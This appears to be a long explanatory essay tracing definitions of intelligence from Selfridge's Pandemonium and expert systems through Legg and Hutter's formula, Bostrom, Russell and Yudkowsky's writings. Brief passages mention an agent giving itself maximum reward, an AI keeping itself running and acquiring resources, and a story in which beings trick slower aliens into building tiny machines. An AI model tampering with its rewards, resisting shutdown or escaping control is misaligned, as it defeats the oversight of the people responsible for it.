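When the machine has to recognise a handwritten letter, the lowest demons store the image. Above them, each feature demon detects one feature, such as a crossbar or a slanted stroke. Each cognitive demon then adds up the evidence for one letter and shouts louder the more it finds. The loudness of the demon for letter j is the sum over all features i of wᵢⱼdᵢ, where dᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image and wᵢⱼ is how much that feature counts for or against the letter. A decision demon at the top picks the letter whose demon is loudest.

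In an invented example, a handwritten A has a crossbar (1), slanted strokes (1) and no vertical strokes (0). The demon for A gives these features weights of 2, 3 and −2, for a total of 5. The demon for H gives them weights of 2, −2 and 3, for a total of 0, so the decision demon chooses A. No demon contains a definition of the letter A, and the decision demon stores no information about letters.

The machine was also supposed to learn by changing the weights slightly, keeping changes that improved its results, dropping feature demons that contributed little, and making new ones by altering or combining the useful ones. Selfridge gave two practical reasons for the design. Handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another. He applied the scheme to hand-sent Morse code, where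 the machine had to tell dots from dashes even though operators vary in their timing.

Early neural networks used a similar method. The perceptron, introduced by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s, also has simple units that add up weighted signals, and a training procedure adjusts the weights after mistakes. In a 1958 demonstration, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Penn connects Rosenblatt's work to the economics of Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a market coordinates knowledge that no single participant has in full. If Penn is right, Rosenblatt and Simon both took ideas about the mind from theories of how groups of people cope with limited knowledge, although Rosenblatt's model did not use explicit symbols.

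Minsky explicitly compared the mind to a society in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the prologue, he set out to show how many small parts, each "mindless by itself", can together make up a mind. He called these parts agents. His main example is a child building a tower of blocks, which no agent could do alone. An agent called Builder calls on Add, which calls on others to find a block, pick it up and put it on top.

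Minsky's agents also come into conflict, which the mind has to manage, whereas Simon's cardholders had a single plan to follow. *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course on Minsky's book, summarises his example of a researcher who is falling asleep over a problem. The agent Work can't switch off Sleep directly, so it uses Anger, which it arouses with a fantasy about a rival, Professor X. The slides also describe Minsky's K-lines, which record the agents that were active when a person solved a problem and can later reactivate them.

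Minsky nevertheless placed the whole society within one person's mind. He had been developing the theory with the mathematician Seymour Papert, and in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977) he described it as being about communication between parts of a single mind, and only "indirectly" about communication between people.

### Knowledge before reasoning

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, led a group at Stanford that built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to practical problems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that such a program's ability comes mainly from what it knows, and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. General problem-solvers were too weak to do expert work. He thought human expertise also depended on specialized knowledge, so a chess master was unlikely to be an expert in algebra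 as well.

His opening example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Each of its 55 rules linked certain ranges of measurements to a conclusion with a stated degree of confidence. Engineers drew up the rules by working through 100 cases with one lung specialist, who was sometimes surprised by the gaps and contradictions they found. PUFF reused the reasoning method of MYCIN, an earlier program for diagnosing infections, without MYCIN's medical rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match. The project took under 50 hours of the specialist's time.

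The reuse of MYCIN's method is good evidence for Feigenbaum's view, because the same reasoning procedure was no use for lung patients until it had the new rules. The test is weaker evidence of PUFF's medical accuracy, since it measured agreement with experts rather than whether patients had the disease. PUFF also still solved a well-defined problem by manipulating explicit symbols, so it was evidence against the importance of clever reasoning but not against most of the problem-solver model.

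Feigenbaum also noticed that experts know more than they can easily explain. He compared the doctorate and the medical internship to a guild apprenticeship, because what the masters know isn't in their textbooks. This is close to Turing's point about absorbing other people's techniques. But the knowledge engineers, whose methods the anthropologist Diana Forsythe later studied firsthand, treated such knowledge as something to extract from an individual. PUFF's specialist had learned from a profession, and the program then had to match an expert's conclusions from a page of measurements.

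### One person's work

Most of these systems had a collective internal design but did a job that one person could do. A student can prove a theorem from *Principia*, a clerk can read a letter of the alphabet, a child can stack blocks, and a doctor can interpret a breathing test. History of Information likewise describes the Logic Theorist as proving theorems as well as a talented mathematician. The early program for balancing work on an assembly line was one exception, but even it did the planner's job rather than the whole workforce's.

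The collective mechanisms in early AI resembled groups of people only in a limited way. Their parts did different jobs, but so do the parts of a car. Selfridge's demons had no knowledge or purposes beyond their function in the machine. People in a group have knowledge and purposes of their own, which is why groups can know more than their members and also why they can fail to agree on what they are doing. Simon had seen this in Milwaukee, where two capable officials could not settle what a playground was for. When he handed out the index cards twenty years later, the participants did not have to agree on a goal, because he and Newell had already decided what would count as a proof.

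## How did intelligence come to mean achieving goals?

In a 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon claimed that general intelligence requires a system for manipulating symbols. They counted an action as intelligent if it was "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapted to its surroundings. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter list that passage alongside a later one from McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The texts that brought this idea into arguments about AI risk left out symbols and made goals central.

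### Cleverer than any man

The mathematician Good had been a statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

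Like the problem-solver model, Good's definition treats intelligence as an individual's ability, because it compares one machine with one man at a time. This leaves a gap in the argument, because teams design computers. A machine might outdo every individual engineer and still design worse computers than a company does, unless it could also do the work of a team.

Good's definition doesn't mention symbols, goals or well-defined problems. Symbolic AI was dominant in 1965, but Good expected designers to need a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. He explained how a brain stores memories and meanings by adapting the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons that fire together are the physical basis of thoughts. From the start, therefore, the argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on symbolic AI.

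Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 talk at a NASA symposium. He predicted that technology would soon create "entities with greater than human intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said little about what intelligence consists of, but he named several ways to reach a superhuman level. A computer might get there by itself, biologists might improve the human brain, people might become closely linked to their computers, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Vinge imagined the network waking as a single entity, although a network of people and machines is not a solitary mind in the ordinary sense.

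### Goals, rewards and simplicity

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and programs. They started with ten definitions from psychologists. One, by Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life within their social and cultural setting. Legg and Hutter found that all ten involve an individual dealing with an environment. The individual can succeed, which implies some goal, and needs to learn, which implies that the environment can be surprising. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". An agent here is anything that perceives and acts.

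The agreement among the ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legg and Hutter picked them for taking a similar view. They discussed other definitions separately, and dismissed Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because it only shifted the problem to defining abstract thinking. They said Anne Anastasi's definition, the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture, fitted their view because culture is part of the agent's environment.

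To make the definition mathematical, they had the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In their example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

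An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
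- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

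The word "expect" matters because Legg and Hutter did not want to reward luck. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth round an intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but this would not make the answer intelligent.

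The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an IQ test the correct answer is 10, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that we already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

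### How the weights choose a winner

A toy case with three environments shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the environments are a button to press, a maze and a board game, and their shortest programs are 1, 3 and 4 bits long. Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic would work the same way.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
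|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Board game | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A's score is 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 + 0/16 = 0.475. Agent B's score is 0.5/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.4375. A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B is perfect at the maze and the board game and A does badly at both. A's lead on the button is 0.2 after weighting, which is more than the maximum of 0.1875 available from the other two environments combined. If all three had equal weight, B would score much higher than A.

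The choice of reference computer can also reverse the result. Suppose on another computer the button takes 3 bits to describe and the maze takes 1. Then A's score falls to 0.2125 and B's rises to 0.625. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that such reversals are possible. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer is simple, but they had no complete solution.

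The environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. The "no free lunch" theorems also show, roughly, that no method beats any other when we average over all possible problems equally. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simple environments more weight. Without that preference, the idea of an agent that is good at achieving goals in general might not make sense.

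Simplicity may still be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A critic could add that scientists prize simple theories, so a measure that rewards finding simple patterns may reflect how they see themselves. That is only a suspicion, and Legg and Hutter's other results don't look like self-flattery.

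Legg and Hutter calculate, for example, that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have very low universal intelligence. It could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. It would score below a basic program that records which actions have paid off, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter also question whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. They would have had little reason to raise this doubt if they simply wanted to put their own talents at the top.

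The measure defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment. No one can build AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, either. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test is "not straightforward".

### One agent and one score

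Legg and Hutter drop the symbolic part of the problem-solver model. Their agent can be a neural network, a person pushing buttons or an impossibly large table of prepared answers. They say they don't care how the agent works as long as it performs well. The agent and its environment exchange symbols, such as "left" or "warm", but the agent doesn't have to reason with them.

The problem-solving part remains in a looser form. A chess program has the rules from the start, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent may have to discover what earns a reward. But the reward is always a number, and a higher number is always better. They admit that rewards do not come from the universe, and that people produce them internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. An agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum. Legg and Hutter thought a separate goal system would be more accurate,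 but left it out to keep the framework simple.

The formula also keeps the solitary part. An environment can contain other agents, including rivals, teachers and whole markets, but the formula counts only the reward of a single agent, π. If a pupil does well because of an excellent teacher, the score goes to the pupil. Legg and Hutter set no limits on what goes on inside an agent, so we could treat a company as one. But the company would then have to act through a single channel and pursue a single total reward, and the calculation would leave out any disagreements among its staff about what they wanted.

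This definition has a documented link to the Dartmouth workshop through Ray Solomonoff, who was there, rather than through the Logic Theorist. According to Legg and Veness, Hutter's theory extends Solomonoff's work on prediction. The definition is also linked to today's laboratories through Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. In a passage that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as a book title in 2002. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, but Goertzel's book and the conferences that followed helped spread it.

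### Bostrom's collectives and Russell's objectives

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought these ideas to a much wider audience. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...", wording that Hendrycks and colleagues still used in 2025. He later explains intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, had already described it in similar terms, as a power to steer the future. Bostrom's mention of means-ends reasoning is poor evidence that he borrowed from Newell and Simon, whose General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis, because philosophers have written about means and ends for centuries.

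Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Bostrom stayed neutral about which abilities a machine would need in order to match or outdo what human intelligence achieves. He did not require it to use symbols, think like a human or even have general intelligence.

Nick Bostrom also rejected the idea that intelligence belongs only to a single mind. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better, not just faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. His examples of collective intelligence include firms, gossip networks, academic communities and humankind as a whole. On this view, a machine that outperforms any single person may still fall far short of humanity's combined ability.

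Bostrom nevertheless described collective intelligence as "collective intellectual problem-solving capacity", so he still defined intelligence as problem-solving when it belonged to a group. He thought groups did best on problems that people can divide up, work on in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. Prony's logarithm workshop fits that description well, but a dispute about a group's goals does not. Bostrom also thought that a group might eventually turn into one large mind if its members became more and more tightly connected.

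In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter had. He called machines intelligent to the extent that "their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives", and defined human intelligence the same way. His definition keeps the single agent and the given objective but leaves out symbols.

Russell accepted this as a definition of intelligence but thought it dangerous as a guide to building machines. If people leave something they care about out of the objective, a more capable machine may do more damage. A machine asked only to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for instance, might turn patients away. Russell proposed building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would have to learn the objectives from human behaviour, so it would not start with a well-defined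 problem.

### What a definition of AGI can leave out

There are also definitions outside this tradition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare definitions of AGI on several choices, three of which directly concern the problem-solver model.

Individualism can apply both to what counts as intelligent and to how researchers test intelligence. Bostrom accepts that groups can be intelligent, but most AI benchmarks give a single model a task to do alone. Blair Attard-Frost thinks researchers should judge intelligence by how someone performs among other people in a particular setting. This would be more realistic, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that it could make systems used in different settings harder to compare.

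Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a kitchen. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg co-wrote, leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, because physical tasks seem no harder to define and score than mental ones. Checking whether a machine has made coffee is at least as easy as judging whether it has written a good essay.

Instrumentality is the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Legg and Hutter, Bostrom and Russell all accept it. It allows Bostrom to imagine a highly intelligent machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, and it underlies his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that intelligence could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They draw on the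 philosopher John Dewey, who described democracy as "organized intelligence" because it brings conflicting interests into the open, where people can judge them.

In the Milwaukee playground dispute, settling what a playground was for would have been an intelligent achievement in Dewey's sense. Legg and Hutter's framework can be used to score intelligence only after somebody has settled that question.

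Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that none of these choices is purely technical, but some suit a given purpose better than others. An engineer assessing whether a system could shut down a power grid needs to know what it can accomplish, but may not need to know how wise it is about goals. The engineer also has to consider whether several systems could do it together.

### Back to mental tests

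Krakauer points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to the psychologists who had studied it for a century. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, as they compare an AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with broad ones such as memory or visual processing above narrower ones.

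Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 of the 10 points for visual processing, and none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so it had no scores for the much stronger models of late 2026.

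This definition lists abilities, which Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided doing when they defined intelligence by its results. It barely mentions goals, and planning a sequence of actions to achieve one accounts for just 1% of the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues also don't say whether a system may qualify by answering prompts, without acting on its own initiative. It is unclear whether a test that measures memory in people measures the same thing in a machine.

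The mind in this definition is solitary. Hendrycks and colleagues include social skills, but only as things one mind does by itself. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps with mould inside at a supermarket, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. This tests whether a system can work out what another person believes, but not whether it can settle a disagreement with that person or work with them.

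"A Definition of AGI" also describes some uses of outside help as ways of hiding a weakness. It calls it a "capability contortion" when a model searches a database because it can't reliably recall facts. The argument is reasonable, since looking up public facts is no substitute for remembering last week's conversation. But someone interested in distributed cognition would count the model and its database as one system, much as we might judge a doctor together with her reference books.

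Adding up the scores causes another problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, warning that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

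They also distinguish AGI from several kinds of dangerous AI. One could engineer a pathogen and cause a pandemic, another could attack power grids or financial systems, and a third could keep itself running and acquire resources. They say any of these could arrive before or after AGI, so a low score doesn't guarantee safety.

### What researchers say they mean

A small group wrote all these definitions, and other researchers may think differently. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields including language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy. Respondents were asked which criteria on a list were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". About 86% chose generalization, the ability to handle new types of data and situations. Adaptability and reasoning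 got 83% each, and problem-solving 74%. Goal achievement came eighth out of ten, with 55%, and embodiment came last, with 23%.

This result may be weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence means achieving goals than it first appears. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and "optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds much narrower than succeeding in a wide range of environments. Respondents who chose generalization and adaptability may have meant something very like Legg and Hutter's definition. The survey also isn't independent of Legg and Hutter's work, because Højer and colleagues built their list of criteria partly from a collection of definitions that the pair had published.

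We can't tell from the survey how many researchers think of intelligence as social, because none of the listed criteria was social. Thirty-five respondents added their own criteria, and social and emotional traits were prominent among these additions. Most respondents were academics, mainly in Europe and North America, and people with a special interest in intelligence were probably more likely to take part.

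Only 29% of respondents agreed that the AI systems of the time were intelligent, and respondents ranked those systems between ants and amoebas. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so these answers are about much weaker models than today's. The finding that 62% thought no adequate test of intelligence existed may be less outdated.

### An arrival without a definition

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test.

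Others supplied their own definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* uses the consultancy's 2025 definition of AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, building tools, and collaborating with people and machines. Forrester sells advice on such matters, but its definition does include working with others. It judged that Astra met the standard for the lowest of four stages and was weakest at collaboration. Google DeepMind has moved closer to the psychologists, and now breaks AGI down into ten cognitive dimensions for testing, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

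The main evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test also compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, because a program that tries everything may eventually succeed without learning much. This is about as close as a practical test has come to Legg and Hutter's idea of an agent facing unknown environments, although the designers choose a limited number of environments and the test doesn't require calculating K.

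Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. 吴 argues that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone, and that the higher one belongs to a specially adapted system. Both scores are genuine, but we can't use Legg and Hutter's formula to determine which one measures the agent's intelligence, because we must first decide where the agent ends and its environment begins.

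## How did rationalist writers picture intelligence and themselves?

Many arguments about AI risk took shape in the rationalist community, the circle around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose members study probability and cognitive bias to think more clearly. Its central writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended college, as the science journalist John Horgan mentions in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build a smarter-than-human AI. The institute later turned to making such an AI safe. The community also had ties to academic writing on the subject. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, mentions starting a reading group on a nearly finished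 draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### Steering the future

Yudkowsky set out his definition of intelligence in an October 2008 post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He used "optimization" to mean steering the future towards outcomes that an agent prefers. He measured it by the fraction of all possible outcomes that would be at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

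"Cross-domain" means that the ability carries over to new kinds of problems. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could play chess better than Garry Kasparov, but it had no way to foresee or prevent him kicking it off the table.

"Efficient" means optimization power divided by the resources used. A program that achieves 10 bits with 5 units of computing is more intelligent than one that achieves 12 bits with 12 units, because it gets 2 bits per unit instead of 1, even though it has less optimization power. The economist Robin Hanson, who ran Overcoming Bias, objected that dividing by "resources" makes little sense, because output depends on many different inputs and it is hard to say which count as intelligence. A physicist's inputs, for example, include a library, a laboratory and colleagues,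 and the definition doesn't specify how much of a discovery to credit to them.

MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) started from Legg and Hutter's definition and called it the "optimization power" concept. This citation is good evidence for part of the transmission claim, but it doesn't connect the definition to the symbol-manipulating programs of the 1950s.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains the difference. Its example is a machine that assigns an 80% chance to a blue sky. If the machine's reward equals the probability it gave to whatever happened, it scores better by exaggerating. Claiming 100% averages 0.8, while reporting 80% averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The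 supplement gives 0.64 because it omits the last term, but the conclusion is the same.) If the reward is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, the machine scores better by being honest. Reporting 80% averages about −0.50, while claiming 99% averages about −0.93. Good predictors with the same information should therefore come to agree.

Steering has no such common standard. Two equally skilled generals can want opposite results, so making a machine more capable doesn't by itself make its goals better. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of hiding its conclusion in its definition of intelligence. That is too strong, because the definition leaves the goals open, and a very intelligent machine could have harmless ones. But the definition does make the ability to get one's way part of what "intelligence" means.

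Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence in a way that allows for groups as well as single minds, though Yudkowsky's best-known illustrations focus more on individual minds. They say that the stock market predicts most share prices better than almost any individual could. Their definition also drops the symbolic part of the problem-solver model, since they compare different kinds of intelligence to a rocket engine and a hamster's muscles, which both produce motion but have very little in common inside.

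### Einstein beside the village idiot

In lectures on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky often drew a line from the village idiot to Einstein to show how intelligence looks in everyday life. He then drew a second line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, the two people close together, and a long empty stretch to the right. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) explains that the two people's brains have the same parts, and that the difference in their design is tiny compared with how much either differs from a chimpanzee's. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

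They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's line represents the distance between brain designs, but a small difference in design can greatly change what a brain achieves. The line also doesn't show that anything could occupy its empty stretch. Yudkowsky admitted that his sense of what belonged there came from science fiction, where he had come across the idea of a planet-sized brain at twelve. He also admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

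The diagram leaves out data, experiments and collaborators, and it doesn't show how much of the gap between chimpanzees and people comes from what people learn from one another. It doesn't simply flatter clever people, though, because it puts their hero, Einstein, next to the village idiot.

*Einstein's Speed*, written the same spring, describes how little new evidence Einstein needed for general relativity. In Yudkowsky's telling, Einstein began with the principles that someone in a closed room should not be able to tell how fast the room is moving, or whether the room is accelerating one way or the rest of the universe is accelerating the other way. He then spent years learning the mathematics of curved spacetime, and wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. He used a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory left unexplained, only to check his answer.

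This account rests on an argument about information. Each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one theory out of a hundred million takes at least 27 bits (2²⁷ is about 134 million). *Einstein's Arrogance* concludes that anyone who hits on the right theory must already have had about that much evidence, even if the theory felt like a hunch. Yudkowsky thought Einstein's evidence came from the existing laws of physics, from which he had learned what a new law was likely to look like.

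Those laws summarised centuries of other people's experiments. Yudkowsky gave these predecessors some credit in *Einstein's Superpowers*, saying that a history of the debates before Einstein had cured him of thinking Einstein was magical. But *Einstein's Speed* leaves out the people who worked with Einstein. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry he needed. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory on Mercury's orbit, and it accounted for less than half of the drift. So Einstein was using the Mercury data well before he finished the theory.

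Yudkowsky also warned against treating Einstein as typical. People remember whoever reached the truth first, often from the least evidence, but many others have tried to reach the truth by reasoning alone and failed. He advised people to gather all the evidence they can unless experiments are too costly or dangerous.

### A society in place of a machine

*That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars start to change, one each second, becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. Each change is one bit of a message. The changes stop after about a month and a half. The 4,194,304 bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. The grid turns out to be one frame of a film from another universe, and the next frame arrives ten years later.

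Two theories remain when the second frame arrives. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. The second frame supports the five-dimensional theory, the third forces a major revision of the equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. Much later, people learn to talk to the aliens who sent the message, trick them into giving humans access to the alien internet, and arrange for one of the aliens to mix some vials that produce tiny machines. The aliens think far more slowly, so for them only three days pass between the first conversation and the machines.

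Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam, reasoning perfectly by the rules of probability, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. That qualification is important because relativity changes Newton's predictions by only about one part in a billion near the Earth's surface, so no webcam film of an apple could give a reason to prefer relativity. The machine could consider the theory, but would need other evidence to learn that it was true.

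The plot depends on new data too. A planet of brilliant people can't settle which theory is right in ten years, but the first 128 bits of the second frame go a long way towards settling it. At first they can't experiment on the other universe, but they test theories by showing students 32 rows of a grid and asking them to predict the other 224. Once they are online, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments.

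They also do all this as a society. Statisticians, cryptographers and physicists work on different parts of the problem, careful thinkers post their doubts on blogs, and rival schools defend their theories for years. Even when most people are frozen, the nine "supergeniuses" who run the Earth are clones "known to work well together".

Yudkowsky explained this choice the next day in "My Childhood Role Model". He thought that if he had described a superintelligence in a box, readers would have pictured a ghost that knew only what someone had told it, and would not have used their creativity to imagine what it could work out. The society therefore stands in for a single machine, the kind of system that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later called a "brain in a box".

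This substitution assumes that one mind could do what generations of people did by disagreeing and checking one another's work. Yudkowsky defended it by pointing to how inefficiently people think. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month. But this calculation leaves out the time needed to find out which insights are wrong. A machine could do that by developing rival theories inside itself, much as Minsky's agents compete within one mind, but it would then resemble the society in the story more than a lone genius.

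In December 2008, during a debate with Hanson about the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky stated his position without using fiction. *What I Think, If Not Why* says that a well-designed mind would need so little data that it could learn first from a small group of programmers and later from a huge pool of electronic data. By 2025, he and Soares gave more weight to experiments. Their supplement says that predicting the physical world often means building apparatus, and perhaps discovering halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

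### Who could build a safe AI

Yudkowsky wrote about how he saw himself, so the evidence here is more direct than it is for the founders of AI. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalls that his parents played down intelligence and told him that experience mattered more. He came to believe that anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it at all, since his own had "affected every aspect of my life and mind and personality". In 1996 he came across the idea of a technological singularity and knew at once that he would spend his life trying to bring it about.

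This is close to direct testimony for the causal claim, because a researcher describes generalising from his own talent to the power of intelligence everywhere. But at first this generalisation led him away from worrying about AI. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he concluded that a superintelligence would necessarily be highly moral. He later called this a "happy death spiral", in which admiration for an idea leads someone to believe more and more good things about it. To argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous, he had to give up some of what he had inferred from his high opinion of himself, but he still believed that intelligence is "the lever that lifts worlds".

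Yudkowsky's early plans relied heavily on exceptional people. A note added to his *The Plan to Singularity* after 2000 replaced an open-source project with a "seed AI", an AI that improves itself, designed by a private research team. In a 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, he wrote that the work would need "deep understanding from everyone on the team". In 2003, aged 24, he wrote a page called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". According to the extracts in Kaufman's *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), he warned there of "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses" and joked that a doctorate in AI might be worse than useless. When Kaufman asked about the page in 2017, Yudkowsky did not retract it but compared it to an old scientific paper whose conclusions he would no longer put that way.

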